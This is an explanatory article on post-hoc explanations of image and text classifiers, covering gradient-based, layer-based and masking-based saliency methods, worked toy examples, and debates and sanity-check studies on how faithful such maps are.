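# Saliency maps, attention and concept-based explanations of neural networks, and how faithful they are

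## What is a post-hoc explanation, and how can one be judged?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. It may be a heat map over a photograph, a weight on each word of a sentence, or a short list of properties such as "striped" or "yellow beak". A neural network that names the bird in a photograph computes its answer through millions of multiplications and additions, and gives a confidence score but no reasons. People who must act on the answer, or repair the network when it is wrong, therefore want an explanation.

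People wanted programs to explain their decisions before modern neural networks existed. MYCIN, an early 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had led to a diagnosis, because those rules were the program. Trained networks contain no such list, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) traces the word "faithful", for an explanation that matches its model, back to 1985. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a programme on explainable AI, and dozens of methods have appeared in the decade since.

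### From pixels to a label

A common test case is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses a classifier that names the right species 84% of the time.

A computer represents the photograph as a grid of pixels, each consisting of three numbers for red, green and blue. The layers of the network transform these numbers in turn, and the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given photograph is its activation. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) splits a typical classifier into two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, which holds nearly all the layers, turns pixels into a coarse grid of activations. Averaging over the grid gives one vector for the whole photograph. The head turns this vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each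 class. The class with the highest logit becomes the label, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

The head is usually a linear layer, which means that it only multiplies and adds:

logit for a class = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the aᵢ are the entries of the activation, the wᵢ are the weights the network learned for that class, and b is a constant. This last step is easy to explain, because entry i contributes exactly wᵢaᵢ. But the bird classifier's vector has 8,192 entries, nobody knows in advance what any given entry stands for, and each entry depends on the pixels through many nonlinear layers.

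Many methods trace the network's output back to the pixels using a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each input number. If raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the logit for "western grebe" by 0.02, the slope for that value is 2. One backward pass through the network produces all the slopes, so gradients take little compute. A slope describes only the effect of a tiny change, so it may poorly predict the effect of blacking out the pixel.

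Explanation methods often use CLIP as a source of words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of each true pair and lowers it for mismatched pairs. CLIP can then score a photograph against the phrase "a bird with a red eye", even though nobody labelled photographs for red eyes. The score depends on how CLIP encodes the photograph and the phrase, and the bird classifier may have relied on something else.

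### Four questions about one bird

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "western grebe". The bird has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye, and the eye helps distinguish it from a Laysan albatross.

A saliency map shows where in the photograph the evidence lay. It scores every pixel or region by how much it mattered to the output and displays the scores as a heat map, which might be brightest around the head. Attention weights exist only in networks with attention layers, chiefly transformers. These networks cut their input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and compute how much weight each token gives to every other. Read as an explanation, attention weights show which tokens the network weighted most.

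Neither kind of answer settles whether the colour of the eye or the shape of the beak mattered. Concept methods address this by estimating how much a property people can name, such as "red eye", contributed to the logit. The newest methods take a single unit or direction in the network's activations, identify what it responds to, and attach a descriptor, which is a word or short phrase. They work on a frozen model, meaning its layers and weights stay unchanged. A descriptor alone doesn't show whether the unit influenced the label "grebe", and Akash and colleagues point out that several methods for naming units never test this.

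### Explain the model, or build a readable one?

The alternative to explaining a network afterwards is to build one that people can read from the start. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two approaches by whether the readable parts are used in the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A heat map fails this test because removing it doesn't change the label. A concept bottleneck model passes, since it first scores named properties and then computes the label from those scores alone. The distinction is less clear for some hybrids, which let extra information bypass the readable parts to protect accuracy.

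Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misleads in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

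An explanation can be false even when the simple model it comes from closely matches the original model's predictions. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A simple model that uses race could reproduce most of those predictions and yield the explanation that someone is high-risk because they are black, even though the original never used race. Rudin criticizes saliency maps on different grounds, because they show which region mattered but not what the network did with it. In one example, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

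Rudin argues that it is often a myth that readable models predict less well. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predict about as well. More generally, many models tend to fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a readable one. The evidence for images was thinner in 2018. It came mainly from networks that compare parts of a photograph with prototypes from training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks were nearly as accurate as the ones they were built from. Rudin acknowledges that readable models require more computation and expertise.

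The "must be wrong" premise seems too strong, because it treats an incomplete account as a false one. A gradient, for example, is an exact but very incomplete description of a network. The race example is much harder to answer, because the explanation there makes a definite claim that is false. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that every explanation loses information, but they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of asking whether it is perfectly faithful. They also warn advocates of inherently interpretable models that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it, and that people had made that claim about attention before experiments cast doubt on it.

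Another reason to explain the model in use is that it makes the decisions. Many readable designs replace the classifier's head with a newly trained predictor, and then, as Akash and colleagues put it, the explained model is "no longer the deployed one". This matters legally in US consumer credit, where a lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of the rule, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An explanation of a different, more readable model would not meet this requirement. Rudin could answer that the lender should have used the more readable model from the start. That is a fair answer for a lender who has yet to choose a model, but it doesn't help an applicant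 who has already been refused under the existing one.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues on more practical grounds that an approximate explanation can help a user predict a model's behaviour or catch its errors. The paper notes that doctors also rely on colleagues whose stated reasons do not replicate the process behind their judgments. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system and its heat maps identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than with the system alone.

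Making language models interpretable may sacrifice less performance than it once did. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built named concepts into the training of language models across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. Their model with 8 billion parameters came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs, which produced the work, has a commercial interest in the result, and the model is much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the result weakens the old assumption that only opaque models can perform well.

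### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can be judged on its faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how right it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much a person's measured performance on a task improves when they have the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because it gives them unwarranted confidence in the prediction. Asking people to rate explanations can't reveal this problem. People need an explanation because they don't know how the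 model reasoned, so their ratings can only measure plausibility.

Hendricks and colleagues trained a text generator to explain a bird classifier's predictions in sentences of the form "This is a western grebe because…". The generator received the photograph's features and the predicted species. It learned from people's descriptions of the birds, and was rewarded when another program could guess the species from the sentence alone. Nothing in this training checked the sentence against the classifier's computation. The researchers acknowledged this by calling the sentences justifications, as opposed to introspection into how the model decided. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017), reported that the generator had described a pigeon guillemot as having an "orange beak" when the beak in the photograph was black. A generator can learn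 to mention features typical of a species even when they are absent from the photograph. The follow-up added a component that checks each phrase against the image. On 100 test images, 85% of attributes were correct, compared with 79% when sentences were chosen by fluency alone. The check makes the sentences more accurate about the bird but does not make them faithful, because a grebe's eye may really be red while the classifier relied on the water around it.

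An explanation can look odd and still be faithful. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) describes a CLIP-based method that gave "cushions" as the explanation for a cat prediction. This answer is suspect because the method matches words to the entire image, so it can name things that are visible whether or not the network used them. The strangeness of the answer is not a reason to distrust it. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient's condition. A faithful explanation of that network would look absurd to a radiologist, but it is the explanation a hospital would need.

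An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on vision models, found that all three faithfulness metrics it tested were poor predictors of how much saliency methods helped people.

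### Why there is no single measure of faithfulness

A network's true reasons are unknown, so every test of an explanation rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which Rudin's race example contradicts. The second is that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if it reasons about them similarly. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently of each other, so that one can test an explanation by removing the parts it marks as important and checking how the output changes.

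Shanklin and colleagues identify a deeper source of disagreement, which is that the same explanation can be read as different claims. A set of scores for the parts of an input might mean that each score predicts how far the output would fall without that part, that the output depends on the top-scoring parts, or that those parts would be enough on their own. Three existing measures match these readings. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the output. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the top-scoring parts, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those parts.

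They use a toy model to show that the measures can conflict even when every calculation is exact. The model has four features, each on or off, and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With the top two features counted as "the important parts", three candidate explanations score as follows.

| Scores for features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
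|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1 out of 20. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other features are present but hardly at all when only feature 2 is, and one number per feature cannot express that. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that each method for generating such scores depends on choices, such as what counts as the absence of a feature, and that a heat map means little unless its makers report those choices.

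Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measure must suit how the explanation will be used. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs factors on which the score depended. An auditor checking whether the stated reasons were enough for a refusal needs factors that support the score by themselves. For saliency maps, deletion tests suit the applicant's kind of question. They remove the top-ranked pixels and record how far the output falls. Insertion tests, which restore those pixels to a blurred image, suit the auditor's kind of question.

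## How does a saliency map score the parts of an input?

A saliency map may score the pixels, patches or coarse grid cells of an image, and it usually scores the words of a text. Some methods compute the scores from the network's gradients and internal layers. Others hide parts of the input and record how the output changes, which requires no access to the network's internals.

### Slopes at a single point

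In a linear model, the weight on a pixel shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one photograph a linear formula approximates it, and the weights in that formula are the slopes that make up the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned those slopes into a map. With S for the logit of the class:

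score of a pixel = the largest of |∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green| and |∂S/∂blue|

The map takes only one backward pass, but whoever makes it needs access to the network's gradients.

The user still has to decide how to display the slopes, and *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that this choice matters a good deal. Absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs. One likely reason is that a dark ball on a bright background has negative slopes and a bright ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative. A few pixels also have such extreme slopes that the rest of the map can look black unless the user caps those slopes.

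Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image by an amount too small for anyone to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel swung widely, although the predicted class stayed the same. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n noisy copies of the image x and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad score = (1/n) × Σ (slope at x + noise)

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked best, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies, so a map takes about 50 backward passes. The researchers judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object, which tests plausibility. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide pixels that mattered. Sarpong and Commey point out that the averaged slopes, if their signs are kept, are the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output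 averaged over noisy copies of the image.

Neither method copes well with an output that has levelled off. Consider a function of two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

Starting from (0, 0), the output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so a tiny change in either input does nothing, and the gradient gives both inputs a score of 0 even though the output would have been 0 without them. SmoothGrad barely helps, because with noise of 20% on each input, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 lands where the gradient is not zero. A bird classifier could behave the same way if the red eye and the beak were each enough to produce the label "western grebe".

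### Adding up slopes from a baseline

To get around this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, measure slopes along a whole route. The user of their method, integrated gradients, first picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. The route runs in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. With a black baseline, this amounts to slowly brightening the photograph. The method averages each input's slope along the route and multiplies it by the distance that input has moved:

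IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the two-input example, the route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). While α is below 0.5, the sum of the inputs is below 1 and both slopes are 1. Once α passes 0.5, both slopes are 0. The average slope for each input is therefore 0.5, and each input changes by 1, so each scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is the change in the output from the baseline. Integrated gradients scores always add up to this change, because each small step along the route changes the output by the sum of each input's slope times the distance that input moves. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each requiring a gradient, and the user can check that the scores add up to the change in the output. A highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points.

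Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method for its mathematical properties, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering images. Four of the properties are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score.
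- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature changes, its score must equal the entire change in the output. The plain gradient has neither property. Theorists have since proved that completeness and linearity limit what can be learned from the scores about a model's behaviour.

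These four properties don't determine the scores. If the route in the example raises x₁ to 1 first and x₂ afterwards, the output reaches 1 before x₂ changes. x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, and all four properties still hold. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single route that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of properties, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods. This makes integrated gradients a natural choice for anyone who wants those properties, but it doesn't show that its scores describe a network correctly.

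### Scores from the network's layers

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where one learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer, where the patterns tend to be object parts and the grid still preserves their positions. The calculation has two steps:

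weight of feature map k: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ, over the Z cells of the grid

score of a cell = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Aᵏ is the activation of feature map k in a cell. If a feature map has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 in the cell at the grebe's head, it adds 2 to that cell's score. The final step sets negative totals to zero, so the saliency map leaves out evidence against the class.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass, part of a backward pass, and access to the chosen layer. Choosing an earlier layer makes the map less specific to the class. The last convolutional layer often has only 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a map can show where a cat is without showing why the network predicted "tiger cat". They multiply it by a finer gradient map to bring out details such as stripes.

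If a classifier averages its last grid and applies a linear head, Grad-CAM describes that head exactly, because the cell scores before negatives are removed add up to the logit, apart from the constant b. It describes the encoder less exactly, because the activation in a cell usually depends on pixels well outside the block that the cell covers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation goes all the way back to the pixels, but it distributes the output score itself instead of computing slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. In the basic version, a neuron k with relevance Rₖ gives each neuron i that feeds it a share in proportion to what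 i contributed:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

The a's are activations and the w's are weights. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. Each neuron adds up the shares it receives and divides the total among its own inputs in the same way, until the pixels have scores.

The rule produces very large scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.99 sum to 0.01, so the two inputs would receive 300 and −299 times the neuron's relevance. One fix adds a small number ε to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. Another gives extra weight, γ, to positive contributions. Users often combine rules. For example, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes a set-up with ε = 0.001 in the final layers and a rule that counts only positive contributions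 in the other layers.

Computing a map takes a single pass back through the layers, but the user needs the network's weights and activations and must choose a rule for each type of layer. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to adjust the settings or mix the rules for each dataset as the main weakness of these variants. Bach and colleagues had already warned that keeping the total constant does not guarantee meaningful scores. In one of their examples, the total stays constant but every input's score has the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction. Other researchers have since adapted the rules to transformers.

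### Hiding parts of the input

LIME, SHAP and RISE need only a model's outputs, so an outsider can apply them to a model whose internals are secret. They require many more runs of the model, and the user must decide what to put in place of the hidden parts of the input.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For an image, LIME first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. It greys out random sets of them, runs the model on each altered image z, and fits a simple linear model g that predicts the output from which superpixels are present. The fit minimizes

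Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the altered image and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The weights in g are the scores. The user chooses the superpixels, the number of samples, the width σ and how many superpixels the explanation may use. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took around 10 minutes in 2016. LIME can also report how well the linear model fitted, which is a useful warning when the network is too nonlinear for it.

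SHAP divides the output among the features using a formula from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players. Features arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. The score φᵢ averages this credit over every possible order:

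φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. In the two-input example, with absent inputs set to 0, the output is 0 with neither input and 1 with either or both. The input added first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5 over the two possible orders.

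Twenty superpixels have more than a million combinations, so the user normally samples them. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME but replaces π with a weight that makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. That weight is highest for combinations with very few or nearly all of the features. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive scores satisfy completeness, give zero to absent features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes v as given, and people disagree about how to define v.

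Suppose a model outputs x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with both equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), calculating v by replacing absent features independently of the known ones gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. Inferring the absent features from the known ones gives each a score of 0.25, because x₂ reveals the value of x₁, even though the model ignores x₂. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with inference, but their approximations can assume that features are independent. Sarpong and Commey describe a lasting dispute over which method to use. Independent replacement can test the model on combinations that never occur, while inference can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses. The second problem seems worse for someone who wants to know what the model computed.

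RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), skips the linear fit. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks that darken some areas, and averages the masks, each weighted by the output it produced:

score of a pixel = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(image × mask) × (the mask's value at that pixel)

N is the number of masks and E[M] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, ignoring the masks' soft edges, a pixel's score is the average output when that pixel stays visible. Masking individual pixels can cause erratic changes in the output, so Petsiuk and colleagues start from random 7 × 7 grids, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and shift them at random. The user chooses the grid size, the number of masks and the chance that a cell stays visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, with one model run per mask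 for each map. When a network reported a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

Another approach is to learn the map. Petsiuk and colleagues mention methods that use gradients to adjust a mask for each image until it affects the output as much as possible. A second network can also learn to produce the map, which moves most of the computation into training, so each new image needs only one quick pass. The result depends on what the second network learned to match. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that explainers trained on regions marked by people do not reflect the model closely. Training on the model's own responses to masked images still leaves an approximation error, and the second network might learn where birds' heads usually are instead of what the classifier used in a particular photograph.

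### Why the methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The two-input function shows how methods can disagree even when the calculations are correct. At (1, 1), each method gives both inputs the same score, but that score varies between methods. Grad-CAM is missing from the table because the function has no convolutional layer.

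| Method | Score of each input | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Effect of a tiny change |
| SmoothGrad, 20% noise | about 0 | Average effect of a tiny change at nearby points |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | Share of the change as all inputs move together from the baseline |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0 | Share of the output passed back in proportion to contributions |
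| LIME | 0.09 to 0.5 | Weight in a linear fit to nearby on-off combinations |
| SHAP | 0.5 | Average effect of adding the input, over all orders |
| RISE | 1 | Average output while the input is present |

LIME's range comes from fitting a constant and two coefficients to all four combinations of inputs. If every combination counts equally, each input scores 0.5. If each removed input cuts a combination's weight to a tenth, each input scores only 0.09, because the fit then concentrates where the function is flat. The RISE scores add up to 2, twice the change in the output. A third input with no effect would score 0.75, the average output over all masks, so only the differences between scores in a RISE map are informative.

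Relevance propagation gives 0 because the part of the function that involves the inputs is switched off at (1, 1), so the method assigns all the relevance to the constant 1. The network max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the same outputs as the original for all non-negative inputs. With γ = 1, relevance propagation gives each input 4/9 in this network and still 0 in the original. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this difference because training could arrive at either network by chance. The objection seems right if the question is how the output depends on the input, but someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer might reasonably want the scores to differ.

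Integrated gradients and SHAP agree in the table, but they do not always agree. For example, they differ on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). SHAP gives each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

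### How the baseline changes the map

Changing the baseline can move credit from one input to another even when the method stays the same. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), but from a baseline of (1, 0) it gives x₁ a score of 0, because x₁ already has its final value, and gives x₂ the full 1. In the earlier function, moving the baseline to (1, 0) makes both scores 0, because the output is already 1 there and no change is left to explain.

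For a photograph, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, the black feathers on a grebe's head score zero even if the network used them to recognize the bird. The same happens to a pure white neck with a white baseline. Smilkov and colleagues make the same point about a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball.

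Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero. Both conditions matter, because a picture of a microscope can be altered to score zero for "elephant", and a map that used it as the baseline would pick up traces of the alteration. Black images and random noise both satisfy the advice but can produce different maps. Other options are a blurred copy of the photograph, the average training image (a uniform grey for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs), or many training images used as baselines in turn, with the scores averaged. Averaging the scores avoids dependence on one arbitrary colour, but they then describe how the photograph differs from typical ones.

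LIME's grey superpixels and RISE's darkened areas are also choices of baseline. Relevance propagation needs no second image, as Bach and colleagues stress, but it still has a reference, which the user doesn't pick. Lundberg and Lee describe it as equivalent to DeepLIFT, a similar method that compares every neuron with a reference value, when all of those values are set to zero. There may be no neutral baseline for a photograph, since every pixel has some colour. The maker of a map can state the baseline and show how the map changes under another reasonable one.

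### What the map leaves out

Even if every method agreed that the grebe's eye mattered most, their maps would not show which property of the eye the classifier used. One classifier could rely on its redness, another on its roundness and a third on its contrast with the feathers around it, and all three could still give identical outputs for this photograph and for every version with parts hidden. LIME, SHAP and RISE would then produce the same map for all three, since they use only those outputs. A gradient has separate slopes for red, green and blue, but the map of Simonyan and colleagues keeps only the largest, and even a slope for one pixel's red value does not show that the classifier relies on the eye being red.

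This gap shows up in Sundararajan and colleagues' study of a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The edges of lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. That is a sensible guess, but the scores give only positions and amounts, which would fit a network that detects sharp contrast as well as one that detects a particular outline. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't address "the logic employed by the network".

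Some properties of an image have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint is everywhere, so no set of superpixels can represent it. To find out whether the tint mattered, someone would first have to think of testing it, then change the colour of the whole photograph while keeping its contents.

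## Do saliency maps pass tests of faithfulness?

A saliency map only estimates how much each part of an input mattered to a network's output, and these scores can be wrong. Since nobody knows the true scores, researchers have randomized a network's weights to see whether the map changes, removed the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes, and created artificial images for which they know roughly what the scores should be. These tests often give conflicting results for the same method, partly because each test has its own flaws.

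### Scrambling the network

A map of a trained network should look different from a map of a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output layer down towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. In the label test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

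Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero at each layer as it computes the gradient backward through the network, failed the weight test. Its crisp, attractive maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. The maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which uses guided backpropagation to sharpen Grad-CAM, also stayed almost the same. In the label test, guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognize it.

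Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. In a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters, for example, the slope at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. Across an even patch of sky, these positions are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same slope. At the outline of a bird, the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the slope. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filters' weights are random.

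Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on how the researchers displayed the map. A bird was still recognizable after several stages of scrambling, and similarity measures that ignored the signs of the scores stayed high. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation between maps from the original and scrambled networks fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The scores scale with each pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, the map of a white digit looks like the digit regardless of the gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found a correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer was randomized. Of the eight methods it displayed, all those that leave the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to the scrambling.

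### What a scrambled network can and cannot show

A correct saliency map can stay the same when a random network replaces a trained one. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks may respond mostly to it, and their correct maps would look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore uses tasks that force a trained network to rely on something a random one would not single out. In one task, each picture showed an object from one group, such as an espresso, beside an object from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Its maps also differed between the two networks when the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

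Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but conclude that the scrambling test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. Their evidence is mainly example maps, which show that guided backpropagation can respond to training but not how reliably it does. The original result still matters to someone with an ordinary photograph of one bird, because if a random network would have produced nearly the same map, the map gives very little information about what the network learned in training.

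A changed map, meanwhile, may be worthless. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a measure that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare two maps A and B, the structural similarity index:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The μ's are the average scores in a patch of each map, the σ²'s are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A low value counts as a good result because it means that scrambling changed the map. But if a method produced random noise, the covariance between any two of its maps would be about zero, so the last fraction would be tiny and the method would score close to the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps do well on this test.

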